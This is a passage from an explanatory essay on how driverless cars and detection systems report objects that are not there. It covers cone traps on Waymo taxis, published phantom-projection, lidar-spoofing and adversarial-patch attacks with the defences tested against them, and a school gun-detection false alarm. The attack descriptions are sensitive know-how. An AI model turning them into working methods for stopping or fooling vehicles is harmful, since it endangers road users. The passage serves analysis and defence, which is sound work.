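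The Corolla is a real obstacle and would have stopped the Waymo without any cones. The cones matter more once the man drives away. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that he occasionally left cars blocked in. A human driver would move the cones or nudge past them. The planners that stopped for cardboard boxes in the laboratory had a similar difficulty, although Waymo's software is different and secret.

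At least one of the cars had a passenger. Jeff Hunley, who filmed the attack, said that he was "more shocked than scared" and that the man probably had not noticed him.

The published costs conflict. Attack of the Fanboy gives about $2,000 for all the incidents so far, while Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. A total of $2,000 across 30 incidents would be about $67 each, which seems too little for professional cleaning. At $800 each, the total would be $24,000. Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones* may explain Cuthbertson's range, since it gives $800 for cleaning and up to $2,000 with downtime and labour included.

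The amount matters because prosecutors based their decision on damage. Waymo sought charges over seven of the incidents, but a deputy district attorney called the dispute a civil matter. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," a spokesman for the office said. Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, disagreed and said the cleaning costs were probably enough for a charge of criminal mischief. The office later said it was collecting evidence of damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. On 3 December, Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reported that it was still unclear whether police could charge him.

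San Francisco prosecutors have been stricter when the damage was plain. In August 2025 they charged a man with three counts of vandalism with damage above $400 and one lesser count, and said they would ask the court to hold him until trial, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). The Independent reports that Waymo has also sued two alleged vandals there. Someone who makes a car stop without damaging it may face much less legal risk, but one decision in Denver doesn't show how the law applies elsewhere, and blocking a road can itself be an offence.

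### A toy sign, crowds and pedestrians

In 2026, residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta put out a plastic children's road sign, hoping that Waymo cars would treat it as an obstruction and stay out. Up to 50 empty Waymo cars had driven in and out between 6 and 7 one morning. The residents had already complained to Waymo and the state's transport department without result, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back*. Eight cars came in despite the sign, and a resident told a local television station that they got stuck trying to turn around.

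There is little evidence for Artvoice's claim that the sign confused the cars. They may have mistaken the toy for a traffic sign, treated it as an obstacle, or got in one another's way at the end of the street. The resident's account, as Artvoice quotes it, doesn't include how long they were stuck. Waymo apologised and said it had fixed the routing with its fleet partner. This removed the reason for the sign but didn't show what effect the sign had on the cars.

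People can stop a driverless car without a sign or cone by standing around it. Motor1 reports that a group in Austin gathered around a Waymo and held up traffic until police made them move. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* describes a man, angry about robots, who confronted a Waymo with people inside. A human driver who felt threatened might reverse, edge forward or drive off over the kerb. Software that let a car do the same would have to distinguish an attacker from a pedestrian who was slow to cross.

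Even a pedestrian who isn't yet in the road can stop a driverless car. CBS Colorado's *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* reports that an empty Waymo stopped in a Denver traffic lane where there was no stop sign, signal or marked crosswalk. The van behind it stopped too, but another car hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. Both drivers had minor injuries. Waymo told CBS Colorado that its car had yielded to a pedestrian waiting on the kerb, who then crossed. The van driver said he saw nobody crossing when the Waymo stopped.

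That crash shows that an unexpected stop can harm drivers two vehicles back, though nobody planned the crash and, if Waymo's account is right, there was no false positive. It also suggests that someone might be able to stop a Waymo on purpose just by standing at the kerb and looking ready to cross.

### What remote staff can do

A stuck Waymo car can request help from the company's remote workers, who send it information and directions but cannot steer it, according to KESQ's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* (2021). In the case it describes, ordinary roadworks in Chandler, Arizona, stranded a Waymo carrying a passenger, Joel Johnson, who filmed the trip.

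The car first paused at a stop sign instead of turning into a street lined with cones. Waymo later said that an employee had given the car "improper" guidance. The car made the turn, stopped again and blocked part of a lane for four minutes, then reversed slightly and blocked more of it. A construction crew removed a cone from its path, but the car didn't move. A few minutes later it drove off while a remote worker was telling Johnson to wait for roadside assistance. It stopped among more cones, then pulled away again as the roadside worker approached. The worker eventually took over and drove Johnson to his destination, about 20 minutes late.

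That was an older car with older software, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a Waymo would behave in 2026. The incident still illustrates how remote and on-site workers divide the work. A remote worker who can see through the cameras that a cone is a prank might tell the car to go around it. Somebody has to come in person if the cone is on the bonnet or a man keeps putting the cones back. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of South Carolina, was surprised that nobody had ordered the Chandler car to stay still until help arrived.

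Remote help can also be slow or absent when a car fails to stop. At a Denver farmers' market in September 2026, staff had to guide an empty Waymo out on foot while shouting warnings to pedestrians, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened when a driverless Waymo drove into a Denver farmers market?* (2026). Denver police said they had no legal authority to issue a ticket when a car has no driver.

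### Cheap obstacles and expensive illusions

The table compares cones with the printed, projected and spoofed attacks described earlier. The entries on the risk of being caught are judgements based on how each attack works, since there are no arrest figures to compare.

| Method | Equipment | Skill | Risk of being caught | Strongest result on a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone or parked car | A cone, or the attacker's own car | None | High, since the attacker stands in view of the car's cameras | Driverless taxis trapped on public streets |
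| Printed sign or road sticker | Paper or stickers, and a computer to design them | Little for a generated picture, more for an optimised pattern | Moderate, since the attacker can leave but the print remains | False signs on dashboards, and a Tesla that steered into the oncoming lane |
| Projected picture | A projector, for a few hundred dollars | Little | Moderate, since the picture vanishes but the projector must be near the road | A Tesla that braked from 18 to 14 mph |
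| Picture on a hacked billboard | Access to the billboard's computer | Enough to break in | Depends on traces left in the computer | A Tesla that stopped for a television on a closed road |
| False lidar points | A laser with a costly tracking system | High | Low to moderate, since the light is invisible but the device needs a clear line to the car | A small research vehicle that stopped at 15 km/h |
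| False radar signals | A programmable radio | High | Low to moderate, since nobody can see the signal | A test vehicle that made dangerous decisions |

Only the cone and the parked car have stopped driverless taxis in public service. They are also the cheapest methods and need no knowledge of the taxis' software. The likelihood of being caught does not seem to have deterred the man in Denver. He repeated the attack about 30 times, although the cars he trapped could film him and his Corolla's registration can be traced to the company that owns it.

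A cone traps a slow or stationary car, and the attacker has to walk up to the car to place it. A projection or a false lidar wall could make a car brake at speed, at a place the attacker chooses, and the image or false wall could then disappear. Someone who wanted to cause a collision might therefore accept the extra effort these methods take. A protester has less reason to, because protesters usually want people to see what happened.

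### Who would want to stop a car

Protesters and annoyed residents have explained their reasons publicly. Robbery and insurance fraud are plausible motives, but none of the incidents above is an example of either.

| Who could gain | What they would gain | Documented or supposed |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters | Publicity for a campaign against robotaxis | Documented in San Francisco |
| Residents | Fewer empty cars in their street | Documented in Atlanta |
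| Vandals and harassers | A target that cannot drive away | Acts documented, motives often unclear |
| Rival drivers | Less competition for fares | Supposed in Denver |
| Robbers | A stationary car with passengers inside | Supposed |
| Insurance fraudsters | A claim after a staged collision | Supposed |

The Denver man is thought to be a rival driver because his car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing service that competes with Waymo. Competition is a possible motive, but he has not explained himself. People were also hostile to Waymo's cars before the two services competed in Denver. In 2020, people in Arizona were throwing eggs at Waymo's vans, and one man followed the vans around all day to egg several of them, according to The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021).

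A stopped driverless car would appeal to a robber because its passengers cannot make it drive away. But its cameras would record the robbery, and remote staff could call the police.

The risk of insurance fraud is harder to judge. After the Denver crash, police cited the driver who hit the van, although a Waymo's unexpected stop had started the sequence. A fraudster riding in a driverless car, or driving just behind it, could try to exploit this by making the car brake, then claiming for an injury when another car failed to stop. But the same trick works with an accomplice who brakes, and using an accomplice avoids the video of the whole scene that a driverless car uploads. That video would show a projected pedestrian, and although it would not show false lidar points, the lidar data would contain an object that was missing from the video.

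### Have criminals used crafted patterns or phantoms?

None of the street cases above involved a projection, a spoofed signal or a picture designed to fool a network. In early 2020, the researchers who ran the phantom tests knew of no real attacks either, but they may have missed some, and others may have happened since.

A successful attack could easily go unrecorded. After a phantom disappears, the driver knows only that the car braked for no visible reason, and would probably complain of a fault. An attack among the 25,900 Tesla incidents that NHTSA counted would look like all the others. That is no reason to suspect there was one, since shadows and software errors are far more likely to explain slowdowns spread across a whole country.

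Robotaxi companies hold better evidence because they can examine what each sensor recorded, but they do not always take it to the police. In Denver, Waymo authorised its investigators to report only seven of about 30 incidents in which a man threw eggs, even though it could see him doing it. Attacks with invisible light are harder to see, so the public record of them is unlikely to be complete. Failed attempts would be even less likely to appear in the records, because the car would just drive past.

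### The cost of ignoring cones

Waymo could make its cars harder to trap by letting them disregard cones more often, but they would then drive into more real closures. If one arrangement of cones in 10,000 were a prank, a car that ignored them all would avoid one trap for every 9,999 real closures it drove into. Hitting a road worker is so much worse than blocking a lane that, by the cost rule for braking, the car should obey cones even if pranks were far more common.

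Waymo's cars have also failed to obey real closures. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

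According to the recall report, the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first would be a false negative, and the second a planning error, which could happen even if the car had detected every cone.

Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and allowed for more remote assistance. All the cars had the software by 29 June, but the problem returned. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, after three of its cars entered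 an active construction closure on US Route 101. The department called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway service in its other markets as well. It filed another recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

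Waymo's cars can both miss real road closures and stop for fake ones. In Denver, a car drove past the barricades of a farmers' market in the same autumn that others sat trapped behind cones. Better recognition of real roadworks could reduce one error without increasing the other. But giving cones more priority, or slowing whenever there might be a closure, also makes fake closures more effective. A list of planned roadworks helps the car to expect real ones, but an unlisted cone isn't necessarily a prank, because crews also close lanes after crashes and burst pipes.

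Police can close a road without cones. On 6 November, Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris, and a Waymo tried to get past. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the officers blocked it with their cars, and that the agency said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. Waymo's other November recall concerned people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

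Sierra Daily News reports that California's new rules require companies to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The rules also let local emergency officials send companies an electronic order to move their driverless cars out of an area and keep others from entering. Because the order does not depend on a camera recognising a cone, a passer-by cannot trigger it by putting one on a car's bonnet. But the company has to be sure that an official sent the order, since a forged one could keep a whole fleet out of part of a city.

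## Ways to check that a detected object is real

A car has to judge from its own sensor data whether a detected object is real. An official can digitally sign an electronic order to keep out of an area, but a picture of a stop sign on a billboard carries no proof of who put it there. Any check will sometimes reject a real object, so it is only useful if it stops enough false detections to justify the real objects it misses.

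### Networks that recognise projections

Nassi and colleagues, who made a Tesla brake for a projected pedestrian, also designed GhostBusters, a check that needs only a camera. When a detector reports a road sign, the software crops the sign and its surroundings from the image and passes them to four small neural networks.

The context network checks, with the sign blanked out, whether a sign belongs in those surroundings. The surface network examines the sign itself, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection. The light network examines brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects. The depth network examines how parts of the picture shift between frames as the car moves. A sign on a pole shifts differently from the wall behind it, while a projection moves with the wall. A fifth network combines the results of these four to determine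 whether the sign is real.

The researchers filmed real signs while driving through city streets at night, then filmed phantoms, which were signs they had projected onto nine different surfaces. They trained GhostBusters on 20,432 of the images and tested it on 5,108. It recognised 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs, whereas a single network trained for the same task recognised 97.6%. When the researchers added GhostBusters to seven sign detectors, the average rate at which phantoms fooled them fell from about 90% to below 1%. The check took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, which is fast enough to be practical.

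The false-alarm rate of zero means that the check rejected no real signs, but the researchers had set the threshold to get that result in their data. Even if all 5,108 test pictures had shown real signs, zero errors would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%. If one sign in a million were a phantom, a check with a 0.06% error rate would reject almost 600 real signs for every phantom it stopped. The test pictures also came from the same drives and the same nine surfaces as the training pictures, which probably made the task easier than it would be on a new street.

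GhostBusters checks only road signs, so it would not have examined the projected pedestrian that made the Tesla brake. *マガイノクラシファイア*, a Japanese paper, describes a similar detector for a drone that follows people. The detector accepted 1.2% of projections as real and rejected 2.6% of real objects. At that rate, a car that let such a check overrule its pedestrian detector might ignore one real person in 38.

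Nassi's team also tested GhostBusters against eight standard white-box attacks. Under attack, the four networks together were far more accurate than any one of them alone. Fooling all four at once is difficult because an attacker can choose what to project but has little control over how the wall behind the picture appears to move.

A printed phantom avoids some of these difficulties. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) used a lottery advertisement whose winning numbers looked like speed limit signs, with a 35 changed to a 30. The researchers stuck it to the back of a car and followed that car around a closed car park with a Mobileye 630 PRO, which reported a 30 km/h limit. The Mobileye also read an unaltered 50 in the advertisement as a speed limit, so an advertiser could cause the same error by accident.

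In other tests, the Mobileye accepted signs in the wrong colours and a sign projected onto the leaves of a tree. The surface network in GhostBusters would probably reject the sign on the leaves. But paper reflects light much as a real sign does, so the light network would have less evidence that the sign in the advertisement was fake. The researchers did not test GhostBusters on the advertisement.

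### Requiring the sensors to agree

Lidar measurements can show that a pedestrian on a poster is flat. How much this helps depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each report a false object in 1% of empty scenes and miss 5% of real objects, and that their errors are independent.

Suppose a car has two sensors whose errors are independent, and each reports a false object in 1% of empty scenes and misses 5% of real objects. If both sensors must agree, the car reports a false object in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of empty scenes and misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%, of real objects. If either sensor is enough, the car reports a false object in 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%, of empty scenes and misses 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of real objects.

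These figures change if an attacker controls one sensor. The table adds a third sensor with the same error rates to show the effect of a majority vote.

| Rule | False object, no attack | False object, one sensor fooled | Missed object, no attack | Missed object, one sensor blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two must agree | 0.01% | 1% | 9.75% | 100% |
| Either of two is enough | 1.99% | 100% | 0.25% | 5% |
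| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 1.99% | 0.7% | 9.75% |

Requiring the camera and lidar to agree stops the car from accepting nearly any flat picture as a real object, but someone who blinds the lidar can then hide any object from the car. Accepting a detection from either sensor prevents this but lets through every projection that fools the camera. A majority vote among three sensors is a good compromise in theory, but the third sensor is usually a radar, which is worse than a camera at detecting pedestrians and cannot read signs.

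The errors may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. Spray from a lorry can confuse a camera and a lidar at once, and a shop mannequin on the pavement has both the shape and the appearance of a person. If one in ten of the camera's false reports has a cause that also fools the lidar, a car that requires both sensors to agree will report false objects in at least 0.1% of empty scenes, ten times the figure in the table.

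Attackers can create such common causes on purpose. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together. Adding a sensor can also introduce new false detections. Thermal cameras help cars detect people at night and in fog, but *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that invisible heat from a lamp could make these cameras show obstacles that were not there.

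### Tests of combined sensors under attack

The rules in the table apply to late fusion, in which the system interprets each sensor's data separately and then combines the results. When a network combines the data earlier, it has no hand-written rule for disagreements and instead learns from its training data how much to rely on each sensor. That reliance varies between designs.

*AdvMTO* (2026) tested how much each sensor contributes to hiding an object designed to escape detection. The researchers replaced either the camera data or the lidar data in clean recordings with data from the disguised object. Replacing the lidar data weakened detection more in a fusion model called BEVFusion, while replacing the camera data weakened it more in another, DeepInteraction. An attacker who can reach only one sensor would therefore want to know which fusion model the car uses.

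Models that combine a camera with radar seem to rely mainly on the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance. The tests disturbed one sensor at a time, using eight kinds of blur or lens distortion for the camera and three kinds of interference for the radar. Moderate camera disturbances badly reduced accuracy, while radar disturbances had much less effect, especially on object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' dependence on detailed camera features and to the filtering they apply to sparse radar points.

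Those attacks were designed to make the models less accurate overall, so they don't show how often the models would detect a pedestrian who isn't there. A model that gives little weight to radar may be hard to fool with false radar signals, but radar is also unlikely to keep it from mistaking a picture of a pedestrian for a real one.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tried to create false objects that appeared in both the camera and lidar data. They took 400 recorded street scenes, pasted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the camera image, and added a matching cluster of lidar points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The perception software reported the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%), succeeding for 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

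The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the attack. On a road, an attacker would have to project an infrared pattern and inject lidar points at the same apparent place, within about a tenth of a second of each other, while the car moved. Khan and Hasan assumed that both had already worked. Their overall figure also doesn't separate the camera's contribution from the lidar's, so it is weak evidence that agreement between the sensors caused the result.

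A simple defence would be to raise the confidence score required for a detection. The false pedestrians that succeeded had a median score of 0.56, barely above the threshold of 0.5, so raising the threshold to 0.56 would have stopped about half of them. But the researchers built their false objects from recordings of real ones, so the system would probably also miss many real pedestrians at that distance.

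The frustum attack makes the sensors agree more easily because it needs no false picture. A camera measures an object's direction well and its distance poorly. If an attacker adds lidar points in front of a real car, along the same line of sight, the camera's box around the real car seems to confirm the false object. Gupta and Passerone report that researchers tested this on three lidar-only designs and on five models that combine lidar with a camera at different stages. Because agreement on direction is easy to fake, a useful comparison between sensors has to include distance and size.

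### Shadows in the lidar data

A solid object stops laser pulses, so a lidar should measure almost nothing directly behind it. If an attacker injects 200 false points to imitate a car, many other pulses will still pass through the space where the car appears to be and return from the road or a wall beyond it.

CARLO, a check that Sun, Cao and colleagues published with their sparse-point attack in 2020, measures how much of a reported vehicle the laser appears to have passed through. It reduced the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. When the researchers built the same information into the detector itself, the rate fell to about 2.3%.

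Small objects are harder to check because they block fewer lidar pulses. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau and colleagues (2021) examined the empty region behind each reported object and identified abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. An error rate of several per cent would be too high if this check alone could cancel emergency braking, but it might be acceptable if the check were combined with other evidence.

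Both checks date from before attackers could inject 6,000 points, which is enough to cover the front of a false car with few gaps for pulses to pass through. Neither check helps with a solid poster or billboard, which casts a real lidar shadow.

### Movement and body parts

Software can also track an object over time and check whether its movement fits the class the detector assigned. *That Person Moves Like A Car* introduced PercepGuard, which does this. It raises an alarm if, for example, a "pedestrian" crosses the picture at the speed of a van, or its bounding box grows in the wrong way as the car approaches. The researchers reported that PercepGuard caught 99% of attacks designed to evade it, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

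PercepGuard checks for real objects that the detector has misclassified. It is less suited to false objects with no real object underneath, such as a projected pedestrian who appears to stand still, because a real pedestrian could behave the same way. The check is more promising against a pattern that makes a flat patch of road look like a vehicle, because a real vehicle would rise above the ground.

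*VOGUES*, by Muller, Man and colleagues, checks whether a detected object has the right parts. It uses pose estimation to locate parts such as a person's arms and legs, then compares the result with the detector's label. This should work well against a fooling image, which can get a high score without any recognisable body, but much less well against a photograph of a person, which has every part in the right place.

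Some false objects exist only inside the camera, with no projection on a wall to examine. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes an attack that creates objects from lens flare by shining patterns into a lens from a distance. Flare depends on the angle between the light and the lens, so a second camera mounted elsewhere on the car should record the object in the wrong place or not at all.

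### Maps and unfamiliar inputs

A map of known signs would have shown that the lottery advertisement on the back of a bus was not a real speed limit sign. Nassi, Shams and colleagues suggest a shared database of signs that cars update as they drive. They also suggest printing a code on every genuine sign that gives its content and location, so that a car could ignore signs without one. They tested neither idea, and they point out that false GPS signals could defeat both by making the car mistake its location.

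The larger risk is missing real signs. Road crews put up temporary limits that no map contains, and a car that ignored unlisted signs would drive past them at full speed. A safer design would respond to an unlisted sign by looking for other evidence, such as whether the traffic ahead is slowing. Maps also can't help identify false pedestrians and vehicles, because real ones aren't on the map either.

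Software can instead reject anything that differs too much from the training data. But even the best filter in the giraffe and zebra tests let through up to 24% of unfamiliar objects. Such filters are also vulnerable to an attacker who knows about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten published methods for spotting altered images by designing new images that fooled the network and also passed the check.

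These filters are aimed at strange inputs, so they would probably accept a phantom, which has the same visual features as a real object.

### Training against attacks, and certified defences

Adversarial training adds correctly labeled attack images to the training data. It requires no extra computing time in the car, but a network may learn to handle only the attacks it was trained on. In 2014, new fooling images could still fool networks trained this way, and more recently, so could newly generated road posters.

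A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind, such as a patch below a certain size, can succeed. ObjectSeeker, one of the best known for object detectors, runs the detector on many copies of the picture, each with a different part covered. If a patch is hiding a pedestrian, at least one copy should cover the patch but leave enough of the pedestrian visible to detect. ObjectSeeker then adds the pedestrian to its results.

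The proof applies only to hiding attacks, as does the one for DetectorGuard. It would be difficult to prove the same thing for appearing attacks by covering parts of the picture, because a covered pedestrian disappears from the results whether it is real or false.

### AdROD

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that changes the detectors unpredictably. For each frame, a program uses random numbers to generate up to ten slightly different versions of a detector. Each version receives the image with its pixels shuffled within small blocks, in an order it has learned to handle. Even an attacker who knows the whole design can't predict which detectors the car will use a moment later.

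In one test, a patch on a stop sign defeated the ordinary detector in 72.8% of frames. Using ten varied detectors and keeping every object that any of them reported reduced this to 19.5%. But this also kept every detector's false positives, which contributed to a large fall in accuracy on ordinary pictures. The full-time version, AdROD-I, therefore keeps only the confident detections and the doubtful ones that the detectors disagree about most. Disagreement is a useful clue because a patch tends to hide an object from some detectors but not others.

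The researchers count an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, puts it in the wrong class or gets its position badly wrong. They state that the work concerns existing objects, so the success rates don't include attacks that make the detector report a pedestrian on an empty road.

They measured false positives on ordinary, unaltered photographs. The table gives counts per 1,000 real objects, calculated from their precision and recall, and running time relative to the undefended detector.

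| Defence | Real objects found | False positives | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 515 | 258 | 1 |
| Adversarial training on people | 499 | 278 | 1 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 503 | 290 | 1 |
| ObjectSeeker | 520 | 265 | 96.6 |
| AdROD-I | 508 | 278 | 13.1 |

All four defences increased false positives, by 3 to 12%. ObjectSeeker came closest to the undefended detector but took almost 100 times as long, which is far too slow for a moving car. AdROD-I ran at only 5.4 frames a second on the kind of computer used in vehicles. A second version, AdROD-II, normally runs one detector and starts the others when a tracked object suddenly vanishes. It reached 68.7 frames a second without an attack and averaged 13.9 during one.

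AdROD's design would not remove a false object. If the ordinary detector reports a pedestrian and the generated detectors find nothing there, AdROD-I keeps the pedestrian in case they missed a real one. AdROD-II reacts to objects that vanish, so a false object that appears does not trigger it.

The same varied detectors could instead be required to agree before the system accepts an object. Suppose that a pattern has a 30% chance of creating a false object in each of ten detectors, independently. If one report is enough, the attack succeeds 97% of the time, but if at least six detectors must agree, it succeeds about 5% of the time. Requiring agreement again makes missed objects more likely. A patch with a 30% chance of hiding an object from each detector would almost never succeed if one report were enough, but would succeed about 15% of the time if six were needed. Patterns that create false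 objects often transfer poorly between detectors, which makes the idea worth testing, but a photograph of a pedestrian would probably fool all ten.

### What the rules require of manufacturers

Carmakers face different rules for deceptive objects depending on the cause. UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and applies in the European Union and Japan but not in the United States. It requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cyber risks, assess those risks for each type of vehicle and show the approval authority that their protections work. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors, so it covers false lidar and radar signals.

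It is less certain whether the regulation covers posters and projected pictures, which the list does not mention. A manufacturer could argue that a printed advertisement is part of the scenery, since the regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting electrical or electronic components from cyber threats. The opposite reading seems better, because the regulation also requires manufacturers to consider relevant risks beyond the list, and somebody who designs a print to exploit a car's network is attacking an electronic component through its camera. Engineers may not share this reading. According to *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), many AI practitioners regard such attacks as a performance issue rather than a security problem.

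ISO 21448, a voluntary international standard, covers dangers that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera reads an ordinary lottery advertisement as a speed limit. It excludes cybersecurity threats. The original advertisement, with its 50, would come under ISO 21448, while the altered one, with its 30, would be left to the cybersecurity rules, although the same software improvement might fix both. If a company's safety engineers and security engineers each assume the other team is responsible for posters, neither may test them.

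The UN's regulation for automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in June 2026, depends less on the cause. It is built around a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, supported by audits, tests and reports from vehicles in use. After so many published experiments, a manufacturer could hardly call a projected image of a pedestrian unforeseeable, so a thorough safety case should cover one. But the regulation leaves much of the choice of test situations to manufacturers and approval authorities, so a car could still be approved without being tested on how it responds to a poster.

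## Weapon detection, medical scans and identity checks

Weapon detectors, medical imaging software and identity checks can all report something that is not there. Their reports go to police officers, doctors and electronic locks rather than to a car's brakes. The harm depends on how quickly the recipient responds and whether a person checks the report first.

### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

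Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland introduced Omnilert in 2023. The software, made by a company of the same name, searches images from existing security cameras for guns. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the software has covered every school since spring 2024 and uses more than 7,000 cameras.

Staff in the district's safety department are supposed to review every alert immediately. If they validate an alert, they call the police, and if they cancel it, nobody takes further action. Principals also receive the alerts, but only for information.

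On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he finished a packet of Doritos and put it in his pocket, and that minutes later police were pointing guns at him (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). The table combines the district's timeline with details from a state investigation and from the four students' November 2026 lawsuit, which IBTimes UK describes in *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

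| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 pm | The software flagged Allen, and Omnilert's own monitoring team approved the alert |
| 7:04 pm | The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
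| 7:21 pm | The police sent officers to the school |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived |

Omnilert's reviewers thought the image showed a gun. The district's reviewers recognised the mistake within two minutes, but the principal then opened the original alert without noticing that they had cancelled it. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that somebody who enlarged the picture on a phone could easily miss the text message saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal noticed the message only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police.

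The officers at the scene could also have caught the error. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. The lawsuit says they handcuffed and searched all four students, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* says they detained four and searched one. They found no gun. No court has ruled on the students' claims.

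The alert reached 15 people before district staff had reviewed it, so the cancellation had to reach all 15 too. If the software had sent the alert only to the reviewers, the principal would have had nothing to report. The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and have everyone view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators. A year later, it told TMZ that it was still using Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

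It isn't clear what the software mistook for a gun. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way Allen was holding it, and said the picture still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips. The Inspector General concluded that the position and angle of his hand had triggered the alert, and that the object extended only slightly beyond his fingers. If so, the software may have relied on a feature that often appears with a gun, much as AlexNet classified red stitching as a baseball.

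### How many gun alerts are false

The lawsuit puts the software's confidence in this alert at 90%. According to the Inspector General, the district has had thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required staff to notify the police. A 90% score can therefore hardly mean that nine out of ten such alerts show a gun, unless alerts with high scores are much more reliable than the rest.

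WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit treats the remaining 99% as false positives. This is probably close to the truth, but the Inspector General's figure measures something slightly different, because a camera that detects the gun on a school police officer's belt is correct even though nobody needs to call the police. Some of the alerts that did go to the police were also false. According to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*, an Omnilert alert brought officers to Parkville High School on a Friday evening a few weeks after the Kenwood incident. They moved the students and searched the building but found no weapon.

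The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that Omnilert produces 12 false positives a day in Baltimore County. He did not explain how he got this number, but it is consistent with thousands of alerts in total. Across the 9,500 cameras that the Inspector General counted, it would be about one false alarm per camera every two years. If each camera supplied just one image a second around the clock, the software would be wrong about once in 70 million images. Almost all the alerts could still be false, the same base-rate problem as in emergency braking.

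If there were 12 false alerts a day and the human reviewers wrongly approved even 1% of them, police would go to a school needlessly about once every eight days.

Omnilert defends sending doubtful images to reviewers by saying that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". By the cost rule for braking, this is reasonable as long as a false alert takes only a minute of a reviewer's time. It is much less reasonable if the alert can reach armed officers without a reviewer's approval, because the officers might shoot somebody.

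Little is known about the benefits of these systems. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) found little or no empirical evidence that they have prevented a school shooting. In January 2025, Omnilert was running at Antioch High School in Nashville when a student killed a 16-year-old and then himself. No camera running the software had a view of the gun, so lowering the threshold would not have helped. The student fired ten shots in 17 seconds. The review at Kenwood took up to two minutes, which is quick for a safety department but much too slow to interrupt such an attack. The software would have to detect a gun early enough for a reviewer to look before the shooting starts.

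### Setting off a gun alarm on purpose

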